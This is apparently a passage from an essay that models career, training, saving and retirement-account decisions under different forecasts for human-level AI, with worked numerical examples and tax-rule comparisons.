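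For a student worried about money, the decision depends largely on how many years of training remain. Suppose the final year of a degree costs $60,000 and completing it adds $20,000 a year to the student's pay. If the student graduates at the end of 2027, the extra pay lasts one year if human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2029, seven if it arrives in the 2030s, and thirty otherwise. After discounting, the expected extra pay is about $73,000 under the short view and $162,000 under the mixed view, so it exceeds the cost in both cases. A person could therefore reasonably refuse to start a degree but, with the same probabilities, finish one that is nearly complete.

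### Changing occupation to earn a living

For someone in mid-career, the early arrival of human-level AI can be a reason to retrain. Suppose an office worker spends 2027 learning a manual trade, at a cost of $50,000 including lost pay, and then works for another 15 years. The trade pays $20,000 a year less than the office job until AI takes over office work, and $30,000 a year more afterwards. AI takes over office work at the start of 2030 if human-level AI arrives by 2029, and at the start of 2035 if it arrives in the 2030s. After discounting at 5%, the worker gains about $50,000 by retraining under the short view, but loses $72,000 under the mixed view and $195,000 under the long view.

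The worker should therefore move only if they put more than about 79% weight on the short view. Even then, it may be better to wait. In Todd's view, people who leave an occupation too early miss the years in which AI makes them more productive and better paid. Software engineers who supervise several AI agents say they are busier than ever, because someone has to review all the code. But if the worker waits, many other office workers might want the same training places at the same time.

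Todd expects a skill to gain value if it has several of these features:

- AI has difficulty doing the last part of the work.
- The skill makes AI itself more useful, as a good engineer's does.
- People would buy far more of the product if it became cheaper.
- Other workers need a long time to learn it.

Accountancy does badly on the third test, since most people need their accounts done only once a year and would simply pay less for them. Healthcare and software do better. Waiting tables in an expensive restaurant is hard to automate but fairly easy to learn, so Todd expects the pay to rise no faster than average. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have already had large pay rises, because there are too few of them and training more takes time.

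Radiology remains the best example of the first feature. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, Todd told Qureshi, so automating the routine part of that work makes them perhaps 20% or 30% more productive. American radiologists earn around $500,000 a year, and their numbers have grown.

These features affect how pay will change, but current pay matters too. Todd would not tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because the pay gap is still large and could take many years to close. He thinks such a student should look for office work that depends on management, social skills or messy problems. For someone who was already undecided between college and a trade, he thinks AI has strengthened the case for the trade, at least until robots improve.

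Todd doubts that anyone needs a job that will still exist in 40 years, because by then either AI will have caused a catastrophe or the world will be so rich that even an unequal society could meet everyone's needs. That seems too relaxed. It depends on governments sharing the wealth, and it offers little to a person with a mortgage who loses a job in 2031, when that sharing might still be years away. Todd himself thinks unemployment of about 10% is quite likely.

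### Advice for people who want to do good

80,000 Hours mainly advises people who want their careers to benefit others. For them, a job in AI safety could be the best choice even if it disappeared in 2029, provided the work mattered most just before then. They also have to consider how much good one more worker would do, which has little to do with pay.

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now thought AGI was plausible by 2030 and wanted to act before governments settled the laws and customs around it. It kept its older advice online but largely stopped producing new material on other subjects. It acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

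By May 2026, Todd was planning around three scenarios. In the first, an automated AI researcher arrives within a couple of years, as people at the leading companies expect, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving fairly soon and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

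Todd advises new graduates and senior officials differently because he guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising through government can do 10 or even 100 times as much good as a new graduate. Under the short view, the chance that human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2036 is about 22%. If experience makes a graduate's work ten times as useful by then, but the arrival of AI would make it worthless, a year of work in 2037 has about 2.2 times the expected value of a year of work now. So even a graduate who thinks AI will probably arrive by 2029 may do more good by preparing for a later date.

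By the same calculation, if an official would be only twice as useful by 2037, a year of their work then would be worth less than half as much as a year's work now, so the official should act immediately. Todd places the best year to aim for where rising ability crosses the falling importance of extra help. More exactly, it is the point where the yearly fall in the value of help cancels the yearly rise in ability. Someone whose usefulness is growing by 50% a year should keep preparing until the value of help is falling by a third each year.

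People can often learn while doing useful work, so the choice between long training and changing career is less stark in practice. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* recommends that people with some experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. It suggests that people under 24 should usually focus on building skills, and people over 30 on using the skills they have. Many of the jobs are in policy, communications or running organisations, so they don't require a technical background.

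The guide also says that spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. If a person has *T* useful years left, a year of training increases their total output when 1.3 × (*T* − 1) is greater than *T*, or when *T* is above about 4.3. 80,000 Hours expects the important period to last between four and 15 years. The training would therefore reduce total output slightly if the period lasts four years and raise it by about 21% if it lasts 15.

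Some people have made such moves successfully. Todd describes Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy and then moved into AI policy. She went on to lead that work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. A particle physicist in the online discussion was moving to AI safety, partly out of altruism and partly to avoid dying. But successful changes are more likely to be written about than failed ones, and Todd admits that many of the jobs have a lot of applicants for each place.

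80,000 Hours thinks that someone who spends five years on AI can probably return to their old path if AGI doesn't arrive. This may be true of a programmer or a civil servant, but it is less true of an academic who leaves before getting a permanent post or a doctor whose licence lapses. The guide tells everyone to have a backup plan, and SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) features Todd's "ABZ" version, which has a main plan, an alternative and a last resort.

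### When a whole community makes the same bet

A person who changes career because of a mistaken forecast loses a few years. If thousands rely on the same mistaken forecast, they all lose those years at once, and the work they would otherwise have done doesn't get done. Under the mixed view, there is a 47.5% chance that human-level AI does not arrive before 2040. That risk may be acceptable for each person, but a community that wants to do good has reason to leave some members working on other things.

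When 80,000 Hours announced its change of direction, one critic wanted it to launch the AGI work under another name and keep the original service alive. The critic argued that nobody could quickly replace an advice service that had spent 13 years improving and earning public trust. The critic also argued that even if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics in the meantime, including experts who don't believe the forecast. 80,000 Hours agreed that such work remains important and that its decision would leave those subjects more neglected, but said that its staff had limited time and that a website covering everything equally would misrepresent how urgent it thought AI was.

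The strongest reply to the critics is that even if several thousand people moved into work on AI risk by mistake, the effect on the world would be small. 80,000 Hours estimated in its guide that fewer than 10,000 people worked full time on the major risks from AI, compared with millions on more familiar social problems. But the effect on a small community would be much larger, especially one whose members get their forecasts, careers advice and job offers from one another. A mistake about dates would then affect all three, and few people around them would be well placed to point it out.

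People who ignore AI can also make a shared mistake. If law students all assumed that 2045 would resemble 2025 and were wrong, they would compete for the same jobs. But if too many people leave a field because of AI, those who remain may do very well. A young mathematician who stays while 70% of the others waver may face less competition for permanent jobs than the survey's respondents expect.

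## Do these forecasts argue for saving less or more?

Saving for retirement resembles long training, because people give up money now for a benefit decades later. But while early human-level AI makes most qualifications less valuable, it could make savings either worthless or more important. If AI kills everyone, or makes everyone rich, people would have been better off spending more beforehand. If it takes over most paid work and governments share little of the proceeds, savings may be most of what a person has to live on. So people can't decide how much to save from a forecast date alone.

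### Save less, save more or change little

Elon Musk gave the best-known advice to save less. On a podcast in January 2026, he told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because "It won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, 2026). He expects AI, robots and better energy technology to produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want. In July he told The Economist that money itself would be irrelevant by 2036 (Fortune, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then said on Fox News that he agreed with Musk about retirement (Raw Story, *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings*, 2026).

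In the longer quotation in HousingWire, Musk said that saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we said are true". That condition is much too weak, because he had also predicted excellent medical care for everyone within five years and free lessons in any subject, and both could come true while retired people still had to pay rent.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has the opposite reason for no longer saving. *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito, 2026) reports that he puts the chance that AI will end humanity at over 50% and has stopped paying into his 401(k), a common American retirement account. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) also covers his decision.

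A more moderate proposal is to scale saving by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time the saver retires. Someone who would normally save $10,000 a year, and who thinks there is a 60% chance it will not have arrived by then, would save $6,000. This rule is easy to use and lets people plan without treating any one forecast as certain.

The argument for saving more is that most people live on their wages, which could collapse if employers can replace workers with AI that is cheap to copy. The owners of data centres, factories and shares could meanwhile grow richer. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) therefore advised building up significant savings before this happens. Governments could replace lost wages with an income for everyone, but they would have less reason to be generous once they no longer needed their citizens' labour. For the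 same reason, they might not protect small savers' property, which weakens the case for saving.

Most retirement economists would change little about how people save. In Business Insider's *Elon Musk said retirement savings 'won't matter' in 20 years*, Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College says most Americans "should absolutely ignore these comments". He doubts Musk's dates and thinks the advice is especially dangerous because Social Security, the US state pension, is short of money and will probably pay less. Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School calls Musk's advice risky and potentially damaging, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026).

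In a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the economist Allison Schrager writes that she expects AI to make people richer and has invested on that basis through an index fund. But she argues that the purpose of saving is "to hedge against an uncertain future", and that people will still need to save even in the best future.

### When an extra dollar matters most

All three positions depend on how much a saved dollar will be worth to its owner. An extra $1,000 matters far more to a person living on $20,000 a year than to one living on $200,000, about ten times as much under the logarithmic utility that economists often assume. The best plan therefore moves money towards the outcomes in which the saver would otherwise be poor, with more weight on the more likely ones.

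Suppose a person earns 100 between now and retirement and saves *s* of it. In retirement they have other income *y*, such as a state pension, and each unit saved has grown to *R* units after inflation. With several possible outcomes, each with a probability *p*, the best amount to save satisfies

1 ÷ (100 − *s*) = the sum of *p* × *R* ÷ (*y* + *R* × *s*) over all the outcomes.

The left side is the value of spending one more unit now, and the right side is the expected value of saving it. If AI changes nothing, with *y* at 30 and *R* at 2, the person saves 42.5, spending 57.5 before retirement and 115 afterwards. This is much more than most people save because the example gives the two periods equal weight, whereas most people work for longer than they are retired. The changes from 42.5 matter more than the number itself.

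Suppose the person will retire in 2040 and holds the mixed view, which gives human-level AI a 52.5% chance of arriving by then. The table divides that 52.5% into three outcomes. The division is only an illustration, and no survey supports it.

| Outcome | Chance | Other income in retirement | Growth of savings | Share of the total value of saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human-level AI | 47.5% | 30 | Twofold | 59% |
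| Abundance | 25% | 300 | Fivefold | 16% |
| Lost wages | 15% | 10 | Fivefold | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 12.5% | None | None | 0% |

The best amount to save is now 36.4, about 14% less than without AI. If the same proportion applies, someone who would normally save 15% of their pay would save about 13%. The cut is small because lost wages, though only 15% likely, account for a quarter of the reason to save (last column), since a person with an income of 10 would badly need the money.

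The next table repeats the calculation for the short and long views, keeping the three AI outcomes in the same proportions. One of the last two columns replaces all the abundance with lost wages, and the other does the reverse.

| View | Proportional rule | Best saving in the model | No abundance, more lost wages | No lost wages, more abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short view | 6.4 | 32.1 | 42.2 | 19.7 |
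| Mixed view | 20.2 | 36.4 | 42.3 | 31.5 |
| Long view | 34.0 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 38.9 |

Moving from the long view to the short view lowers saving by about eight units. Under the short view, switching between lost wages and abundance changes saving by more than 22 units. In this example, saving depends more on who will receive the income from human-level AI than on when it will arrive, though people argue much more about the timing.

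The chance that human-level AI arrives affects how much this person should change their saving, but not whether they should save more or less than the 42.5 they would save without AI. If the only possible outcomes of AI were lost wages and abundance, the person should save more when lost wages are over 60% likely, given that AI arrives. If the only possible outcomes were lost wages and catastrophe, the threshold would be 77%. In the main example, lost wages make up 29% of the AI outcomes, so the person should save a little less.

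### Why the proportional rule gives 20

The proportional rule gives 20.2 (42.5 × 47.5%), far below the model's 36.4. Almost all of the gap comes from the rule's assumption that savings are worthless whenever AI arrives. Under the same assumption, the model gives 22.0. It gives 28.0 if savings keep their value under abundance, and 36.4 if they also keep it when wages are lost.

So the rule is about right for someone who expects AI to bring either extinction or unlimited wealth, but it works badly for anyone who thinks they have a real chance of becoming poor.

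If the only possibilities were catastrophe and an ordinary retirement, the chance of catastrophe would have to reach 85% before the best amount to save fell to zero. At 50%, the person should still save 23.3. Soares's choice makes more sense if he expects survivors to be rich. If catastrophe and the abundance in the table each had a 50% chance, the best amount would also be zero. Someone who shares his fears but thinks human-level AI might not arrive until 2070 should keep saving something.

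Musk predicts more extreme abundance than the table assumes. In the model, a person who is certain of a retirement income of 300 should still save 20, because savings grow fivefold. They should save nothing only if they expect at least 500, five times what they will earn before retirement.

The positions also differ in how much a person loses by following the wrong one. The last column of this table shows that loss under the mixed view, as an equivalent cut in everything the person spends before retirement.

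| Policy | Amount saved | Loss compared with the best amount |
|---|---|---|
| Save nothing | 0 | 50% |
| Proportional rule | 20.2 | 8% |
| Best amount in the model | 36.4 | None |
| Ignore AI | 42.5 | 1% |

Ignoring AI costs this person about 1%, and only about 3% under the short view. This is a better argument for the retirement economists' advice than any claim that Musk's dates are wrong, because it holds even for someone who thinks human-level AI will probably arrive by 2030.

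The model also leaves out the chance to change course, which makes saving somewhat more attractive than it appears from these figures. A person who has saved too much by 2032 can spend the excess once the future is clearer, unless a catastrophe comes first or pension rules lock the money away. Making up for saving too little is harder, because fewer years remain and the person may have lost their job.

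### How much the returns matter

The assumed returns are fairly generous. For someone retiring in 2040, the middle of the saving period and the middle of retirement are about 17 years apart. Over that time, twofold growth means about 4% a year after inflation, which is reasonable for shares but high for government bonds. Fivefold growth means about 10% a year, which assumes that ordinary savers own the assets that gain from AI. Their actual returns could be much higher or lower.

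The table shows results for other returns under the mixed view. The last column is for a more cautious person, for whom doubling spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter rather than a half. Without AI, this person would save 32.6.

| Growth of savings if AI arrives | Logarithmic utility | More cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold, as in the main example | 36.4 | 26.3 |
| Twentyfold | 40.4 | 24.3 |
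| Twofold, the same as without AI | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| None | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| Fivefold with abundance, but halved if wages are lost | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| Fivefold with abundance, but wiped out if wages are lost | 28.0 | 23.2 |

High returns make saving more attractive to the first person, but they let the cautious person reach a safe income with a smaller pot. The prediction that AI will make shares soar is therefore a reason for only some people to save more. The cautious person's best reason to keep saving as usual is the fear that savings will lose half their value just when wages disappear.

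Neither person would save more at any of these returns than they would without AI. The example would show higher saving only if it included someone with more to lose.

### People with decades of wages ahead

The person retiring in 2040 already expected to live mostly on savings and a pension, but someone aged 30 expects to earn for most of the next 35 years. We can represent this by setting other income in the second period to 100 if AI does not arrive and keeping everything else the same. The best amount to save is now 25 without AI, 28.1 under the mixed view and 29.4 under the short view.

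The same forecast therefore implies that the older person should save about 14% less and the younger one about 12% more. If wages collapsed, the younger person's income would fall from 100 to 10, but the older person's only from 30 to 10. This difference reconciles much of the advice to save less with Todd's advice to save more. Even the proportional rule needs an exception for people who think AI will take their job soon.

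AI may also shorten careers. The Center for Retirement Research's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* (2026) discusses reports that some older workers are retiring instead of learning to use AI, and that layoffs at some technology firms are affecting older staff. Retiring early leaves fewer years to save and more years to pay for. Ignoring pensions and investment returns, a person who works for 40 years and is retired for 20 must save a third of their pay to spend the same amount every year. Retiring five years earlier raises that to 42%.

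If human-level AI is very close, saving can help a young person only so much. Saving 15% of pay for three years, without investment returns, covers about six months of normal spending. That would be useful during a search for new work, but it can't replace a lifetime's wages. A young person who expects human-level AI in 2029 depends mostly on what governments decide to do, however much they save.

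### What worried workers plan to do

Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI seem more likely than other workers to plan on saving less. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) studied the employed respondents in a survey of about 1,300 American household heads. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the next year rose from 11% to 21%. About 10% of respondents in the December 2025 survey feared losing their own job to AI. After adjusting for income, age and other differences, these workers were about eight percentage points more likely than others to expect to save less.

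This contradicts the usual theory of precautionary saving, in which people save more when they expect their income to fall. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that many of the worried workers were already short of money. Among people who could afford less in 2025 than the year before, 35% expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those who could still afford the same goods. The researchers also treated saving as separate from investing, so a worker who planned to move money from a bank account into shares might have reported saving less.

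In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55% of American adults had enough saved to cover three months' expenses. The rest would need such savings in an ordinary recession too, so their reason to build them up doesn't depend on any forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. The survey also shows that advice to save more is of little use to people with nothing to spare. It doesn't suggest that people have taken Musk's advice.

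### What interest rates should do if people expect AI

If many people expected abundance or catastrophe, their saving decisions would show up in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less and borrow more. People who expect to die before they can spend their savings do the same. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract money. With logarithmic utility, and leaving uncertainty aside,

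real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth in spending + yearly chance of catastrophe.

With 1% for impatience and 2% for growth, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if investors come to expect 10% growth, or if they still expect 2% growth but see an 8% chance each year that AI will kill everyone. A 50% chance of extinction within 30 years, spread evenly, would add about 2.3 percentage points to the yearly interest on a 30-year bond.

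Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to test early dates for AI. They pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, so either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or they were badly underestimating it. Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the theory. They later found that countries with faster actual or expected growth tended to have higher real rates, although several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship.

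Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth produces. If growth only meant more of what we already buy, each extra dollar would soon be worth very little to us. But if AI led to a treatment for sale that added 20 healthy years to a person's life, people might save more to afford it. Faster growth would then raise interest rates by less than the formula suggests.

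### Saving as a race

The same forecast can lead people to save far more if wealth determines who controls AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an AI that replaces all human labour when it arrives, after which productivity grows by 30% a year. One setting in the model determines who receives the income that workers used to earn. Every household gets an equal share when the setting is zero, while at one, a household that is 10% richer when AI arrives gets 10% more of the AI labour.

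With equal shares, households expect to be rich later, so at first they spend more than the economy produces by running down its capital. With shares in proportion to wealth, they start by saving about 80% of what the economy produces. The table gives the initial one-year interest rates under two forecasts of when AI will arrive.

| Who gets the AI labour | Ajeya Cotra's forecast | Metaculus forecast |
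|---|---|---|
| Every household equally | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| Households in proportion to their wealth | 9.85% | 16.34% |

A saving rate of 80% is absurd as a prediction, and Maresca calls it extreme. The model assumes that everyone holds the same beliefs about AI, and it ignores catastrophe. Still, the model supports the result of the simpler example, since changing who gets the income moves the saving rate from below zero to 80% even when the date stays the same.

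The race is also wasteful. Because the households are identical, they all save more, none gains a larger share, and all have less to spend in the meantime. A real person whose neighbours mostly ignore AI could do better, because saving more would increase that person's share. American interest rates have been far below 10%, so most people don't seem to have joined such a race.

### What bond yields show

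A low interest rate could have many causes, so Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how rates change when investors get news about AI. The first version of their study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found that yields on US government bonds fell around model releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

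The falls in yields were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users moved their forecast date for general AI earlier. Yields began falling before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models. Andrews and Farboodi checked that the result did not depend on any one, two or three releases, and compared the changes with those around central bank meetings and economic announcements. The pattern held up fairly well. But 30 permanent falls of a tenth of a percentage point would have lowered yields by three percentage points, and long-term American yields did not fall nearly that much. Either the effect faded or other news offset it.

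The fall in yields is surprising, because investors who expected either abundance or catastrophe should have pushed yields up. Under a simple model, the average release lowered investors' forecast of growth in spending by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. On this reading, seeing AI improve made investors less convinced that it would transform the world.

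Economists have proposed several other explanations. Maresca argued in 2026 that good news about AI may favour people who own shares while making other households, who hold mostly safe bonds, expect to be poorer. Those households would then want more bonds, which would push yields down. Ricardo Caballero suggests that the gains go to wealthy people who save much of their income, which also increases demand for safe assets. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

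The first explanation is essentially the argument for saving more, applied to bond yields. It holds that yields fall because AI is advancing and some people fear for their incomes, whereas in the simple model they fall because investors expect less from AI. A saver would want to act differently in the two cases, but can't tell from yields alone which explanation is right.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit the first explanation, but other readings are possible.

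A sharp rise in real yields would indicate that investors had begun to take early dates seriously, but a saver couldn't tell from it whether to expect wealth or extinction. In the theory, "doom" and "bliss" affect bond prices in exactly the same way, because money is useless in both. Other market evidence conflicts with the evidence from low yields. Wachter and Wachter (2026), whom Andrews and Farboodi cite, calculate that technology companies' huge spending on AI implies high expected economic growth, though with great uncertainty.

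The sample also ends in December 2025, before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic. But if a person retiring in 2040 trusted low bond yields completely and therefore adopted the long view, the best amount to save in the main example would rise from 36.4 to 40.3. It would rise more, to 42.3, if the person instead kept the mixed view but expected lost wages in place of all the abundance.

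## Where should savings be kept when the date is so uncertain?

At a London party in the summer of 2022, an AI safety researcher said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need one. Another guest described the conversation in an online essay, and in early 2024 its readers discussed what they were doing with their own savings. Several were still paying into pensions. One joked that people working to prevent a catastrophe could treat their pension as a bonus for doing the job well. An Australian, impressed by a week of new AI releases, regretted every dollar in their retirement fund. These people chose to discuss AI and pensions in public, so we can't infer from their answers how common either choice is, even among people who expect human-level AI soon.

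Jeff Kaufman writes in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that he has met people who keep all their savings in ordinary accounts because they expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them before they grow old. He thinks this is often a bad decision in the United States, because the chance of needing money in old age is large enough to plan for and American retirement accounts are less restrictive than people assume. The tax rules mostly support his second point.

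### Employer matching and the 10% charge

Employees pay into a traditional 401(k) before income tax and pay the tax when they take the money out. Some employers match these contributions in part or in full, and the IRS's *401(k) plan overview* uses the example of 50 cents for each dollar. Employees always own what they put in, but they may have to stay in the job to keep the match. According to the IRS's *Issue Snapshot* on the subject, an employer can withhold the whole match from someone who leaves within three years, or release it in steps over six.

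The IRS's *401(k) resource guide* says employees can generally withdraw their contributions only after leaving the job, reaching age 59½ or suffering a hardship such as a threatened eviction. If they withdraw before 59½, they usually pay a 10% charge on top of income tax. A 401(k) therefore suits someone who fears losing their job to AI, because they could withdraw the money once the job ended. It is much less useful to someone who wants to enjoy the money before a catastrophe, because wanting to spend it doesn't count as a hardship.

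Suppose an employee puts $1,000 of pay into a 401(k), the employer adds $500, and the employee leaves after three years and withdraws everything. The money grows by 5% a year, and the employee's income tax rate is 22% throughout. The alternative is to take the $1,000 as pay, invest the $780 left after tax in an ordinary taxable account, and pay 15% tax on the gain at the end. The table also includes a Roth IRA, a personal retirement account funded with after-tax money.

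| Account | Balance after three years | Left after tax and the 10% charge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxable account | $903 | $885 |
| 401(k), employee keeps the whole match | $1,736 | $1,181 |
| 401(k), employee keeps 40% of the match | $1,389 | $945 |
| 401(k), no match | $1,158 | $787 |
| Roth IRA, everything withdrawn | $903 | $864 |

Even after the charge, the fully matched account leaves the employee with a third more than the ordinary one. Any match above about 12 cents on the dollar would leave them with more. So someone who stops paying into a matched account because they expect human-level AI in 2030 may be giving up money they could have spent in 2029.

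Without a match, the charge makes the 401(k) the worse choice. On these figures, untaxed growth would make up for the charge only after the money had grown almost sevenfold, which takes about 40 years at 5%. The charge matters less to someone who has been out of work, because their tax rate may have fallen. At a rate of 12%, the matched account leaves $1,354 and the unmatched one $903, which is at least as much as the ordinary account leaves.

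The IRS lists more than twenty exceptions to the 10% charge, and several could help someone who has lost their job. Someone who leaves an employer in or after the year they turn 55 can draw on that employer's 401(k) without the charge. A traditional IRA, the personal equivalent of a 401(k), doesn't have that exception, but it has others for college costs and for health insurance during unemployment. A 56-year-old who moves money from a 401(k) to an IRA to pay for retraining therefore gains the exception for college costs but loses the one for leaving an employer at 55 or later.

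Savers of any age can also avoid the charge by taking roughly equal yearly payments. These must continue for five years or until age 59½, whichever is longer, so a 35-year-old would be committed for more than 24 years.

### Roth accounts

Roth IRAs are the most flexible of these accounts. Withdrawals come from contributions first, and savers can take those out at any time without tax, as the IRS's *Ten differences between a Roth IRA and a designated Roth account* explains. The saver in the example could take back the $780 after three years and leave the other $123 to grow. If they took out everything, they would pay tax and the charge on the gain, and end up with slightly less than in an ordinary account. In a Roth 401(k), by contrast, every early withdrawal includes a proportional share of the gains. Kaufman suggests moving the money to a Roth IRA before withdrawing it, though some employers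 allow this only after the employee has left.

A saver under 59½ who withdraws gains from a Roth IRA through a series of equal payments avoids the 10% early-withdrawal charge but still owes income tax on them, according to the IRS's *Publication 590-B*. Kaufman is too optimistic when he writes that such withdrawals are tax-free after five years. Before 59½, gains are tax-free only in a few cases, such as disability or up to $10,000 towards a first home.

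He also points out that retirement accounts are better protected from creditors, and that American means tests generally ignore them. This could matter a lot if wages collapsed and governments supported only people with few savings, but a government might write new rules for such a scheme.

### Pensions that stay locked

Britain makes early access much harder. HMRC's *Pensions Tax Manual* gives the normal minimum pension age as 55, rising to 57 in April 2028. Someone aged 40 now who lost their job to AI in 2031 would have to wait until 2043. People who withdraw the money early can owe 55% in tax, according to the government guidance *Pension schemes and unauthorised payments*. In the American example, a 55% charge would leave $781 of the matched account, about $100 less than the ordinary account.

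In Australia, people born since July 1964 can't withdraw their superannuation before 60, with very limited exceptions, according to the ATO's *Conditions of super release*. The Australian who regretted saving therefore had a better reason than an American with the same forecast. Ignoring tax, a 50% match on a locked account is worthwhile only if the saver values a dollar available at 60 at least two-thirds as much as a dollar available at any time. Many people who hold the mixed view would probably still accept that trade, but not for all their savings.

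### Reserves, fixed debts and early spending

Money that someone may need soon after losing a job has to be easy to reach and unlikely to have fallen in value. A loan from a 401(k) is a poor substitute, because the borrower must make repayments at least every quarter, just when their wages have stopped. Savers currently gain little extra yield by tying their money up for longer. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports yields on December 4 of 4.8% for two-year US government bonds and 5.02% for ten-year bonds.

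A long debt at a fixed rate is partly a bet on human-level AI, because the repayments would become trivial if AI made everyone rich and would stop if it killed everyone. Suppose a homeowner borrows $300,000 for 30 years at 7%, paying about $24,200 a year. If interest rates then rose to 11% because investors expected very fast growth, the remaining payments would be worth only about $210,000. But the house would probably lose value too, since buyers couldn't borrow as much. And an owner who lost their job to AI without becoming rich would still owe $24,200 a year.

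That last possibility is a reason to hold cash alongside the debt. A homeowner with $50,000 to spare could repay part of a 7% mortgage or put the money in two-year bonds at 4.8%. Choosing the bonds costs about $1,100 a year before tax but keeps enough money available to cover two years of mortgage payments, which seems a fair price for someone who thinks their job is at risk.

Some people who expect human-level AI soon spend more now. One person whose expected date moved 20 years earlier within a few months sought counselling and compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. They still save for retirement but spend more freely, throw more parties for friends and family, and have moved into AI work.

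AI is only a weak reason to hurry purchases that can wait. In the last section's illustration for the mixed view, there was a 12.5% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance of lost wages by 2040. Someone who puts off a $5,000 trip from 2027 to 2040 therefore has a 27.5% chance of never taking it, if lost wages would make it unaffordable. But the $5,000 would grow to about $8,300 at 4% a year after inflation, which would be very useful to someone without wages. A trip with an elderly parent is more urgent because of the parent's age, with or without AI.

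### AI shares as insurance against losing a job

If AI takes over most paid work, the companies that supply it may become extremely valuable. An office worker who lost their wages to AI would then gain from owning shares in those companies. A commenter in the online discussion *how much money should we be saving for retirement* argues that AI laboratories, chipmakers and large technology companies are good bets because the stock market has not priced in early AGI.

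Buying shares that would gain from AI as insurance against losing a job is a separate argument from buying them because the market underestimates the chance of early arrival. Suppose a share will be worth $300 if human-level AI arrives by 2030 and $50 if it doesn't. If investors give early arrival a 40% chance, the share should cost about $150, ignoring interest and any allowance for risk. A buyer who agrees with the 40% expects no profit on average, but would still double their money if AI arrived early and they lost their job. A buyer who thinks the chance is 60% values the share at $200, so they expect a profit as well.

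If investors already give early arrival an 80% chance, the share costs $250. The buyer who puts the chance at 60% then expects to lose $50 on average, despite thinking human-level AI will probably arrive by 2030. The share is also much weaker insurance, because it gains only 20% if AI arrives.

Most people could not afford enough AI shares to insure against losing their pay, even if the shares were fairly priced. If the shares rose fivefold, $10,000 of them would gain $40,000, or eight months of pay for someone earning $60,000 a year. Replacing ten years of that pay would take $150,000 of shares.

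The biggest gains may also go to companies whose shares the public can't buy. Anthropic was not listed on a stock exchange until November 19, 2026, when it began trading as a $1.5 trillion company (AP, 2026). Someone who had correctly predicted its success two years earlier could not simply have bought shares through a broker, and OpenAI is still unlisted. Governments could also tax the winners heavily. If they used the money to support people who had lost their jobs, shareholders would lose some of the insurance their shares provide but would also need it less.

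For people who work in AI, these shares can add to the risk. If AI companies run short of money, an engineer at one of them could lose a job and most of their savings in the same month. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, which still left most of their holdings tied to their employer. The shares might protect them if AI replaced Anthropic's own researchers, because the company would then probably be doing very well, but not if they lost their jobs in an industry slump, which is more familiar to technology workers.

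### The falls of autumn 2026

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for human-level AI earlier, and AI shares fell sharply. During trading on November 5, Nvidia fell 9%, AMD fell 15%, and an index of chipmakers fell by as much as 11.2%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. UBS analysts thought pauses in construction could threaten around 30% of the new American capacity expected in 2028. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index entered a correction, which usually means a fall of at least 10% from a recent high (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026).

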